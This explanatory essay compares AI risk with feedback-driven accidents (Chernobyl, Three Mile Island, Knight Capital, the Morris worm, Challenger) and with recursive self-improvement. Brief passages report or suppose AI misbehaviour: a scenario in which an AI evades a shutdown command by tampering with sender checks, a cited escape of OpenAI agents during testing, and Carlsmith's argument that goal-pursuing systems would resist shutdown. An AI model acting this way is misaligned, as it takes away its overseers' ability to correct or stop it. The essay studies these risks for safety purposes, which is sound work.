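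The balance is delicate. If just one more of the 1,340 slow neutrons ended up in the fuel, k would rise to about 1.0014. Operators adjust k with control rods, which absorb neutrons, so pushing the rods in lowers k and pulling them out raises it.

### How late neutrons make a reactor controllable

Suppose k is 1.001, an excess of 0.1%. In a water-moderated reactor, a neutron released at the moment of fission takes about 0.0001 seconds to cause the next fission. If all neutrons were like this, there would be 10,000 generations in a second, and power would grow by a factor of

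1.001<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 22,000

A reactor running at 1% of full power would be on course to reach 220 times full power in one second, too fast for any operator to react.

Real reactors are much slower because a few neutrons arrive late. Some fragments of split nuclei release a neutron only when they decay, which can take from a fraction of a second to more than a minute. According to DOE's *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, from a training handbook of the US Department of Energy, these *delayed neutrons* make up 0.65% of the total for uranium-235. The others are *prompt neutrons*. The IAEA manual gives an average delay of about 12.6 seconds, so the average time between generations is:

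(0.9935 × 0.0001) + (0.0065 × 12.6) ≈ 0.082 seconds

This is about 800 times longer than for prompt neutrons alone. Dividing it by the excess of 0.001 gives an e-folding time of 82 seconds, which is how long power takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Brigham Young University's *Lecture 17 notes* give 83 seconds by the same method. The true figure is somewhat shorter, because the neutrons with the longest delays lag behind when power is rising and contribute less to the growth. A formula in the IAEA manual that allows for this gives about 55 seconds. With prompt neutrons alone, the e-folding time would be a tenth of a second.

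The time available shrinks quickly as the excess grows. The following figures come from a fuller calculation that uses the DOE data on six groups of delayed neutrons:

| Excess of k over 1 | Time for power to grow 2.7-fold |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 55 seconds |
| 0.3% | 7 seconds |
| 0.6% | 0.4 seconds |
| 0.8% | 0.06 seconds |

Raising the excess from 0.1% to 0.8% makes the reactor's power grow almost 900 times as fast. Above about 0.65%, the reactor reaches *prompt criticality*, where prompt neutrons can sustain the chain reaction by themselves and delayed neutrons no longer slow its growth. An operator who had only seen an excess of 0.1% would have no experience of how the same reactor behaves at 0.8%.

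The margin also shrinks as the reactor runs, because some of the uranium turns into plutonium-239, which produces only 0.21% of its neutrons late. In the IAEA manual's example, the share of late neutrons falls from 0.70% when the fuel is fresh to 0.54% at the end of the fuel's life.

### Heat can damp the reaction or speed it up

The heat from fission also changes k. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, the same water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons. If power rises, the water warms and expands, so it slows fewer neutrons and the rate of fission falls. The fuel has a similar effect that acts sooner. As it heats, its uranium-238 nuclei vibrate more and absorb neutrons over a wider range of energies, which leaves fewer to cause fission. A small rise in power therefore tends to reverse itself without anyone intervening.

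This damping can be strong enough to stop even a prompt-critical reaction. Operators of TRIGA research reactors deliberately take them past prompt criticality to produce short pulses of power. The IAEA attributes this capability to the reactors' specially designed fuel. As the fuel heats up, k drops and the pulse ends. Whether a chain reaction leads to disaster therefore depends on how its growth changes k, as well as on how fast it grows.

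The Soviet RBMK reactor, the type at Chernobyl, could respond in the opposite way. It used graphite to slow neutrons and water to carry away heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons. When the water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons while the graphite kept slowing them, so k rose. The extra fission then boiled more water. Engineers call the steam bubbles "voids" and say such a reactor has a *positive void coefficient*.

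This effect depended on the state of the core. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also known as INSAG-7, reports that losing all the water would have lowered k in a core with fresh fuel. In a core that had been running for some time, it would have raised k by four to five times the delayed-neutron fraction, which is the margin before prompt criticality. According to the design documents, losing water would lower k in both cases. At normal power, other effects outweighed that of the steam and kept the reactor stable, but they did not under the conditions the staff created on the night of the accident.

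### What happened at Chernobyl

On 25 April 1986 the staff of Unit 4 were reducing power for maintenance. During the reduction, they planned to test whether a turbine still spinning after losing its steam could supply electricity until the backup diesel generators started. The reactor produced 3,200 megawatts of heat at full power, and the test plan called for at least 700.

Shortly after midnight, power dropped to 30 megawatts while the staff were switching between control systems. They could raise it only to 200 megawatts, largely because of xenon-135, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons very strongly. Most xenon-135 forms over several hours from the decay of iodine, and a reactor at steady power destroys about 80% of it with neutrons. When power falls, the iodine goes on decaying but fewer neutrons destroy the xenon, so it accumulates. The staff compensated by pulling out almost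 all the control rods, then decided to run the test at 200 megawatts.

Pulling out the rods made the void coefficient more strongly positive. It also left the rods so far out that they couldn't quickly reduce the reaction. The operators broke a rule that required the equivalent of at least 15 rods to remain in the core, but they probably didn't know the current figure. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk, needed 10 to 15 minutes for each result, and became unreliable during the test. The operators also thought the rule was for keeping power even across the core. Nobody had made it clear to them that it also affected how the reactor would respond to steam.

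The test began at about 1:23 a.m. Four of the eight coolant pumps were drawing power from the slowing turbine, so the flow of water began to fall. The water was already close to boiling as it entered the core. According to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button at 1:23:40. Three seconds later, alarms showed that power had passed 530 megawatts and was rising too quickly.

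The shutdown probably made things worse. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod. When the rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water underneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so an emergency shutdown first increased the reaction at the bottom of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. Xenon had almost separated the core into an upper and a lower half, each with its own chain reaction, so the lower half could run away while absorbers were still entering the top.

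The space around the core could withstand the steam from two burst fuel channels. When many more burst, the pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne plate above the core, breaking the remaining channels and exposing the core to the air. By one estimate, power peaked at about 100 times the reactor's rated capacity.

Experts disagree about what started the final power surge. The IAEA report suggests that falling water flow contributed by producing more steam, and that the descending control rods were probably decisive. A reply in Nuclear Engineering International rejects the explanation about water flow, arguing that the flow fell by only 10% over 36 seconds, that the automatic regulator compensated, and that power did not increase before the operator pressed the shutdown button. If so, the emergency shutdown triggered the surge as well as making it worse.

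### From the operators to the design

In 1986 the IAEA's advisers largely accepted the Soviet account, which blamed the operators for a series of violations. In their 1992 report, they withdrew several of these accusations. No rule had prohibited running the reactor below 700 megawatts, although the advisers thought there should have been one. The staff had permission to disconnect the emergency cooling system, and disconnecting it probably made no difference to the accident.

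They had also blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down automatically when the turbine stopped. This shutdown would have inserted the same faulty rods, so it might only have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier. The 1986 report, however, claimed that it would have saved the reactor.

Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the problem with the rods in 1983, three years before the accident. The chief design engineer told other plants about it and promised changes but made none, apparently because people widely believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. A 1975 accident at a Leningrad reactor had also revealed weaknesses in the design, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know what had caused it. The Soviet authorities had also not acted on the lessons of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States.

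The 1992 report criticises the operators most strongly for changing the test on the spot when they knew the reactor was not in the state the plan required. But it concludes that the reactor's physical characteristics mattered most, because they made the unstable behaviour possible.

Considering what would have happened under different conditions supports this change of emphasis. More careful operators would probably have called off the test, and the reactor would not have exploded that night. But the IAEA's advisers list other events that could have started almost the same accident, including a failed pump or a burst fuel channel. If the reactor had had a negative void coefficient and properly designed rods, the same mistakes would probably have led to nothing worse than a failed test. Following the same reasoning, engineers later added up to 90 fixed absorbers to each core, changed the fuel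 to reduce the void coefficient, and made the emergency rods faster.

Neither diagnosis refers to the reactor's intelligence or goals. The operators had goals, including finishing the test, and more knowledge would have helped them. But the chain reaction needed only a multiplication factor above one and feedback that pushed it higher. Feedback can therefore make a system dangerous regardless of its goals or intelligence.

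### Why unstable systems are harder to control

A system is unstable if a small disturbance grows when nobody corrects it. The control engineer Gunter Stein argued in *Respect the Unstable*, a 1989 lecture published as an article in 2003, that unstable systems are harder to control than stable ones by an amount that engineers can calculate.

Stein's simplest example is balancing a stick upright on one hand. Most people can balance a broomstick but nobody can balance a pencil, because a shorter stick falls faster and a person can make useful corrections no more than about twice a second. The difficulty rises steeply for sticks shorter than about a foot and a half (Stein 2003).

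The mathematics behind this comes from Hendrik Bode, an American engineer. He showed that in an ordinary feedback system, reducing the effect of some disturbances increases the effect of others. An autopilot that holds an aeroplane steady in slow changes of wind may make it respond more strongly to quick gusts. If we measure these gains and losses on a logarithmic scale and add them up over all frequencies, from slow disturbances to quick ones, the total gain can never exceed the total loss. Halving the effect of disturbances over one range of frequencies means, for example, doubling it over another range of the same width. In an unstable system, the total loss must exceed the total gain, and the faster the system runs away, the larger the difference.

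Stein calls the quantity that Bode added up "dirt" and compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, who creates a heap in one place by digging in another. An unstable system starts with extra dirt that no design method can remove. The designer also has limited space for the heap, because real motors, sensors and computers respond reliably only up to a certain speed.

If a designer spreads the extra dirt as evenly as possible, disturbances grow by a factor of

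e<sup>π × rate of runaway ÷ fastest useful response</sup>

For a person who can respond at up to 12 radians per second (about two cycles per second), this comes to about 1.6 for a ten-foot stick, 4.4 for a one-foot stick and 8 for a six-inch stick. The person can't avoid this penalty, even before trying to do anything else, such as keeping the stick in one place.

The designers of the X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings, learned about this limit late. At some speeds the plane was as unstable as a one-foot stick. Several teams worked on its controls with advanced software that did not show them the limit. Stein used Bode's result to show that no controller could have met the usual military safety margins with the available hardware. The X-29 flew only because the authorities relaxed the requirements, and it completed 374 test flights without an accident. Stein's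 rule of thumb is that the controls should respond at least ten times as fast as the system runs away.

He estimated that the Chernobyl reactor ran away at about the same rate as a ten-foot stick falls, which is slow enough for a person to balance the stick by hand. But at that rate, power grows about sixfold every second, and the control rods took 18 seconds to insert fully. Whether a process is too fast to control depends on the controller as much as on the process.

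Stein also pointed out that controls can stabilise an unstable system only within limits. If a disturbance is large enough, the controls reach full strength or full speed and the system keeps running away. Small tests might never reveal this, because the system stays stable until it crosses the limit. His account of Chernobyl relies on the 1986 version of events, including the claim that the safety circuits could have saved the plant. The 1992 report undermines that claim but not his point about instability.

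### Reactors as a comparison for AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discuss Chernobyl in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book on superintelligent AI. They use reactors, space probes and computer security as examples of engineering problems that are hard for reasons AI would share. A reactor can change faster than people can respond, its reaction amplifies itself, and the margin between useful power and an explosion is narrow. Complications such as xenon can push it across that margin. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI would combine these difficulties, and that engineers understand it much less well than they understood reactors.

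The online essay *AI Risk in Terms of Unstable Nuclear Software* uses the comparison to argue, as Russell does, that harm doesn't require malice. It also says the danger has nothing to do with AI being smart. But in its scenario, a system with the wrong goal breaks through its containment with "well-strung words and advanced designs", which would take a great deal of intelligence.

The essay also contrasts careless AI companies with a nuclear industry built on solid theory and strict tests. Chernobyl fits this contrast awkwardly, because the theory was good enough to identify the faulty rods and the industry still left them in place.

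In their reviews of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Clara Collier, writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, and the philosopher William MacAskill objected that its case relies on a sudden leap in AI capability. If AI improves gradually, people can learn from the failures of weaker systems before they face stronger ones. The same objection applies to the comparison with reactors. But Soviet engineers ignored the warnings they got at Leningrad and Ignalina, so gradual progress doesn't guarantee that people will learn from early failures. A sudden leap is more likely if AI has something like a reactor's chain reaction. The comparison also leaves out how a machine that pursues a goal differs from a reactor.

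### Does AI research have a chain reaction?

In AI, the most likely source of a similar feedback loop is AI that speeds up AI research. A better system helps researchers build its successor sooner, and the successor helps even more. People usually call this recursive self-improvement, while *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls it an "intelligence recursion". The paper regards guiding a population of rapidly changing AI systems through one as an open-ended problem that a technical fix would not solve.

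A process can feed on itself without running away. The IAEA manual gives the example of a reactor with a multiplication factor of 0.8 that also receives 100 neutrons from another source in every generation. The total rises at first, but then it levels off:

100 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 500

The chain reaction makes the source five times as effective, and then the growth stops. With a factor of 0.9 the total would level off at 1,000, and with 0.99 at 10,000. It would grow without limit only if the factor were 1 or above.

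We can think of human researchers as the source. Suppose each advance they make enables AI systems to contribute another 0.2 of an advance, and each of those contributions leads to further ones in the same proportion. Progress is then 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 1.25, times as fast as it would be without AI, which is a real benefit but not a runaway. If the figure rose to 0.9, progress would be ten times as fast, and a small further increase to 0.95 would make it twenty times as fast.

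Evidence from Google DeepMind suggests the figure was still low in autumn 2026. In October, the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

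A few weeks later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International reported the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

Both statements could be true. A company can release models more often without improving them faster overall. AI may also be making up for the growing difficulty of the research, in which case progress would have slowed without it. Or the situation may have changed between October and November. The October report deserves more weight because it is based on measurements over time, whereas Kavukcuoglu did not say how large the effect was. But the October figures cover only one company, and a steady index can't show what would have happened without AI.

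AI could write most of a company's code without making progress much faster. Suppose, with invented figures, that writing code takes 30 of the 100 days needed to develop a new model. If AI makes this part ten times as fast, the project still takes 73 days. Even if coding took no time, it would take 70. The other steps, such as running experiments, training the model and waiting for chips, limit how fast the project can go, much as delayed neutrons normally limit how fast a reactor's power can rise.

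The slow steps also give people time to notice a problem and intervene. A reactor becomes far more dangerous when its chain reaction no longer needs the late neutrons. In AI research, the comparable change would be AI systems taking over the steps that still wait for people, such as deciding which experiments to run and checking the results. The share of code changes that need a human is one rough sign of how close a company is to this, although much of AI research isn't coding. Progress could remain steady while that share fell, since a shortage of chips might still hold it back. If the shortage then ended, progress could speed up abruptly, with fewer people in a position to slow it down. Nuclear engineers can calculate in advance that a uranium-fuelled reactor stops needing the late neutrons at an excess of about 0.65%, but nobody has an equivalent figure for AI research.

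## How connected systems and self-copying programs escape control

### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

A nuclear reactor can destroy itself even after its chain reaction has stopped, as one did on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at about 4 a.m., and the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as they should. But radioactive decay keeps heating nuclear fuel after a shutdown. Pressure rose in the pipes around the core, and a relief valve opened to let steam out. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open.

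Instruments in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, so the operators didn't know that cooling water was escaping. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor vessel, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators instead judged it by the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer, which was high. They worried that this tank would fill completely, so they reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and the core overheated. Very little radiation escaped. The two million people in the area received an average extra dose of about one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

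In *Accidents, Normal*, the American sociologist Charles Perrow counts four separate failures at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together the failures produced a situation nobody had foreseen, and the operators made it worse by following their training. More than half of the core melted. All of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not realised what was wrong.

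Perrow explains such accidents by two properties of a system. One is *interactive complexity*, which means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators don't expect. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another is complex in this sense, but an assembly line is not. The other property is *tight coupling*, which means that one part's failure reaches the next before anyone can step in. Perrow classifies whole industries by these properties:

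| | Predictable interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear power plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines | Universities |

A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. When part of a dam fails, engineers understand what is happening but may have no time to stop it. The top right-hand cell is the only one where small failures both combine in baffling ways and spread too quickly to correct. Perrow calls the result a *normal accident*, meaning that the possibility is inescapable in such a system, not that it happens often.

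Extra safety devices may not help, because each adds more parts that can interact. It is also unclear who should be in charge. Tightly coupled systems need quick decisions from people at the top, who can see the whole system, but only operators close to the equipment can make sense of unexpected interactions. Perrow concluded that people should redesign, shrink or abandon the systems that could kill hundreds at once.

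Perrow's theory covers fewer disasters than people often suppose. He says that neither Chernobyl nor the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, was a normal accident, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in both cases. He also found that catastrophes need a lot of bad luck. The US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as Bhopal, but each lacked something needed for a catastrophe, such as a crowded neighbourhood or the right wind. When computers around the world had trouble with the date at the start of 2000, the failures stayed isolated, which Perrow took as a sign that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

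### Can a well-run organisation avoid such accidents?

Other researchers replied that some organisations run hazardous systems for decades with very few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied US air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which they called *high-reliability organisations*. They attributed the good records to expert staff, constant attention to small problems, and backups for equipment and people. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

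Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that both sides misjudged the systems they were discussing. Engineers deliberately made air traffic control loosely coupled. Controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors that barely affect one another, so they usually have time to correct a mistake. The high-reliability researchers also studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when commanders could postpone flights in bad weather. Stopping is a good emergency measure only if the system is safe once it has stopped. A sailor can safely call off a landing on a carrier because the sky around it is usually empty, but a pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport may fly into the path of another aircraft.

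Leveson and colleagues also object that Perrow's categories don't match accident rates. Commercial aircraft fall in his most dangerous category but rarely crash, while mining, which he considers loosely coupled, has killed many people. The objection is only partly fair, because Perrow's theory concerns accidents caused by unexpected interactions, and he attributes most mining accidents to the failure of single components. Perrow admitted a more damaging problem, which is that he may have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly from how often it had accidents. That would make the theory circular.

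Individual cases can't easily settle the dispute. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons and found that they fitted Perrow's theory better. Leveson and colleagues reply that the same near misses could be evidence of either good luck or good defences in the weapons. They propose applying Perrow's two properties to particular designs instead of whole industries. Engineers can then reduce the coupling in a dangerous design, though this usually makes it somewhat less efficient.

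### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Perrow's accidents begin with failures, but some accidents happen when every part works. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson describes one at a computer-controlled chemical reactor in England. The programmers had been told to make the computer respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving all the controls as they were. One day, catalyst had just entered the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and kept the flow low, as specified, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

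More reliable parts would not have prevented this. Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), therefore separates *reliability*, meaning that a part does what its specification requires, from *safety*, meaning that the whole system avoids unacceptable losses. A chemical factory that runs without interruption while poisoning its neighbours is reliable but unsafe.

Barrett and colleagues use a method based on Leveson's model, STAMP, in which an accident is a failure to keep a process within safe limits. In the English reactor, enough cooling water had to flow whenever catalyst was present. Investigators ask why nothing enforced that limit, and the answer may involve a computer, a manager or a regulator as well as a valve.

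What does anyone need in order to enforce a limit? Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), who study safety management in nuclear power, name four necessary conditions. The operators at Three Mile Island met only the first two:

- A goal. They wanted to keep the core cool.
- A way to act. They had working emergency pumps, and a second valve that could close off the leak.
- Observation of the system's state. They couldn't see that the relief valve was open or how much water covered the core.
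- A model of how the system responds. They believed that a full pressurizer meant a full reactor vessel, which was false once steam had formed elsewhere in the pipes.

The operators were able to act, but because the last two conditions were missing, they turned down pumps that would have saved the core.

### Applying the model to AI

Barrett and colleagues use this approach to list ways people could lose control of an AI system in operation. They start from the action a controller should take, such as an emergency shutdown, and ask how it could go wrong. The controller might fail to take it, take it when it isn't needed, take it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long or too short a time. They think the two timing errors could be especially hard to avoid, because an AI system may act much faster than the people supervising it.

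Analysts then look for causes in each part of the control loop. Many of these causes concern the controller's model, which here means what the operators believe about the system. The operators may believe that it pursues one objective when training has given it a slightly different one, and their tests may not reveal the difference. They may also underestimate what it can do and rely on safeguards designed for something weaker, or overestimate it and use it for work it can't do. In this analysis, wrong objectives and unexpected capability are therefore both things the operators have got wrong about the system.

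Correcting the operators' beliefs would not always be enough. A company may know it should switch off a system but refuse because its revenue or a vital service depends on that system. A regulator may relax a rule after a few years in which only luck prevented an accident. In a more exotic scenario, an AI system evades a shutdown command by tampering with the check on who sent it, so that the real operator appears to be an impostor.

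The method works well as a checklist. Barrett and colleagues tried it on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in online chats, and found that many items on their general list applied. But the exercise doesn't show that the list would prevent accidents, and they don't compare the method with others. Their detailed analysis covers only people directly supervising a system that contains AI, and leaves out groups of interacting AI agents, systems that improve themselves, and people who deliberately undermine control.

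### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Simple software can also act too fast for its supervisors. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of an error in a program that could not learn or plan. The following account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

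The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges. Knight was updating it for a new trading scheme that began that morning. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005, Knight's programmers had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and they didn't test Power Peg afterwards.

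A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., orders carrying the flag reached that server and activated Power Peg. Without its counter, the program kept sending small orders long after it had filled the original ones.

Just 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. The SEC doesn't report how the loss grew minute by minute, but the final loss averages about $10 million a minute.

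Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent 97 e-mails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". The messages weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account that had a limit of $2 million. At the average rate, the unwanted positions would have passed that limit within the first second. Staff were supposed to know the limit, but reaching it didn't stop any orders. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the unwanted ones came from. The monitoring screen fell behind because of the volume of trades.

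The staff had no written instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. They tried to repair it while it was still trading, and guessed that the new code was causing the fault. When they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, the old function became active on those servers too.

Perrow's theory describes the start of this accident well. A forgotten function, a reused flag, a misplaced counter and a missed server were each harmless alone. Leveson's theory better explains why the accident cost so much. Knight had a goal and could have shut the system down, but it couldn't see clearly what was happening and had the wrong model of the cause. An automatic limit on unwanted positions would have stopped the trading almost at once, even if nobody had known about Power Peg. By the counterfactual test, the disaster required neither a more intelligent trading program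 nor a harmful goal.

### The Morris worm

Knight could have ended its accident by disconnecting eight servers, but a program that copies itself onto other people's computers is much harder to stop. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a *worm*, a program that spreads from one computer to another without help from users. According to the American appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. The worm got in by exploiting faults in common programs and trust between connected machines, and by guessing passwords. It did not destroy files, and Morris meant it to use so little computing time that nobody would notice it.

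The worm was designed to check whether a computer already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would protect their machines by faking a positive result, so he made the worm copy itself about one time in seven even when the check came back positive. He expected the extra copies to disappear when someone restarted the computer, which typically happened every week or two.

This rule meant the worm could keep multiplying even after it had infected every vulnerable computer. Suppose it has reached that point, and each copy contacts c of those computers before a restart removes it. Under this rule, each copy produces c ÷ 7 new copies on average. This is the worm's multiplication factor, and it exceeds one when c is more than seven. If restarts come once a week, one contact a day is enough to keep the number of copies steady, and a program can make contacts far faster than that. If the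 worm had never reinfected a computer, the factor would have fallen to zero once every vulnerable computer was infected.

The programmer Donn Seeley recorded the worm's effect on a computer at the University of Utah. The worm arrived at 8:49 p.m., and by 10:06 so many copies were running that the machine was unusable. An administrator killed them all at 10:20. By 10:41 new copies had arrived and the load was higher than before.

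Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, later recalled that the often-repeated figure of 6,000 infected computers came from somebody's guess that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm might have reached 10% of them. The court gave firmer figures for the damage, with estimated costs of $200 to more than $53,000 at each site.

Morris soon realised that the worm was spreading much faster than he had planned, but he had not built in a command to recall it. He and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help. Some sites had also disconnected themselves to keep the worm out, so they could not receive advice. Programmers at several universities took the worm apart and published repairs within days. Once the repairs had closed the weaknesses it used, the worm had no way to find new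 ones.

### Joy's argument about self-replication

Many of the computers that the worm attacked ran software based on a version of Unix that Bill Joy had helped create. In 2000 Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired*. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than the weapons of the twentieth century because their products could copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, but one robot could become many. He also feared that small groups could misuse these technologies with little more than knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons require rare materials and large installations. He proposed giving up some lines of research altogether.

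Self-copying increases the harm a single mistake can do. The harm from an ordinary faulty machine is limited by the number built, and recalling them all is at least possible, while a self-copying machine needs to escape only once. But copies also need a suitable environment. The worm needed computers with particular faults, and it stopped spreading when people repaired them. In a reply to Joy, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid objected that he described technologies as if society would do nothing about them.

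Joy acknowledged that runaway copying on computer networks had mostly been a nuisance, and he worried more about copies that could do physical damage. Advanced AI falls between these cases. It is software, so it is easy to copy, but running a large model takes expensive chips, which makes it harder to hide than a computer worm. How far copies could spread therefore depends partly on how well people guard those chips.

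### How organisations get used to danger

Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake. It fixed that problem but didn't ask whether its other systems could send out bad orders. People can also ignore warnings more gradually. After studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people break a safety standard, nothing terrible happens, and the breach slowly becomes normal practice.

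Engineers had seen for years that hot gas was eroding the rubber O-rings that sealed *Challenger*'s booster rockets. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The night before the last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that the rings might fail in the cold. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. Vaughan concluded that the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe, because their organisation had taught them to see the damage as routine.

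Safe flights were weaker evidence than they seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times before *Challenger*'s last mission without losing a crew. Even if every launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be about 38%:

(24 ÷ 25)<sup>24</sup> ≈ 0.38

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are prone to the same drift, however capable their systems become. It compares the companies with the organisations behind *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. It attributes the drift to pressure to produce, reassurance from past success, divisions within an organisation that keep warnings from those who could act on them, and regulators who lose their independence. Boeing's own employees, for example, did much of the safety certification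 that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

Their evidence is strongest for the last cause. AI companies largely write, apply and enforce their own safety policies, and outside bodies often lack the expertise to check them. The evidence on blocked warnings is weaker because Barkett and colleagues rely mainly on researchers who left AI companies and publicly complained that products came before safety. These accounts matter, but people who leave in protest are not representative of staff. The paper also cites the escape of OpenAI's agents during testing in July 2026, though one incident can't show that standards had been slipping beforehand.

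Barkett and colleagues chose their historical cases because each ended in a well-documented disaster. They acknowledge that such cases can show how drift works but not how often it leads to failure. Research on high-reliability organisations has the opposite weakness, since the organisations were chosen for their good records. Perrow noticed the general problem that investigators find certain conditions at a plant that had an accident, but nobody examines the plants that had the same conditions and no accident.

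The comparison is also imperfect because engineers could measure the damage to an O-ring, while it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal. Another difference is that AI companies discuss their dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did, although Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough when the pressures remain.

Researchers could test whether AI companies are learning or drifting when they revise their safety policies, though nobody has yet done this systematically. They could collect every published revision and compare the dates with other events. If the companies are learning, changes should follow new findings about safety. If they are drifting, the rules should loosen when a competitor releases a new model.

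## What changes when the system itself pursues an end

Cold weather made *Challenger*'s O-rings more likely to fail, but the rings did nothing to hide the damage from the engineers who inspected them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith writes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and hard to stop from spreading, but it isn't "*trying* to not get cleaned up". He argues that some future AI systems could be different, because a capable system that needed power to achieve its goal would work against the people who wanted to stop it.

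Carlsmith considers systems that outperform the best humans at something important, such as science or hacking, and that plan using a model of the world. That model must also cover how the system's power over people would affect what it could achieve. AlphaGo makes plans, but its model contains only a Go board, so it cannot plan to keep its computer switched on. A system that persistently pursues a goal will therefore resist shutdown only if its plans, or the process that shaped it, take shutdown into account.

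In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at about 5%, a figure he calls subjective and highly unstable. A year later he raised it to more than 10%. His contrast matters for engineering even if both figures are far off, because safety engineers usually assume that safeguards fail independently, that a system will behave in use as it did in tests, and that a repaired fault stays repaired.

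Carlsmith acknowledges that germs and computer viruses are a closer comparison to AI than contamination is, although, like contamination, they don't plan. They help show how much persistence can achieve without intelligence.

### Safeguards that no longer fail independently

Engineers protect dangerous industrial plants with several layers of safeguards, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which extra layers reduce the chance of failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion. Five layers that each fail 1 time in 100 would achieve this, but only if one layer's failure did not make the others more likely to fail.

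Layers can share a weakness even when nothing is working against them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that failures may become correlated if important institutions depend on the same AI models. The same problem arises when a company uses one copy of a model to write code and another to check it, because both copies may overlook the same mistake.

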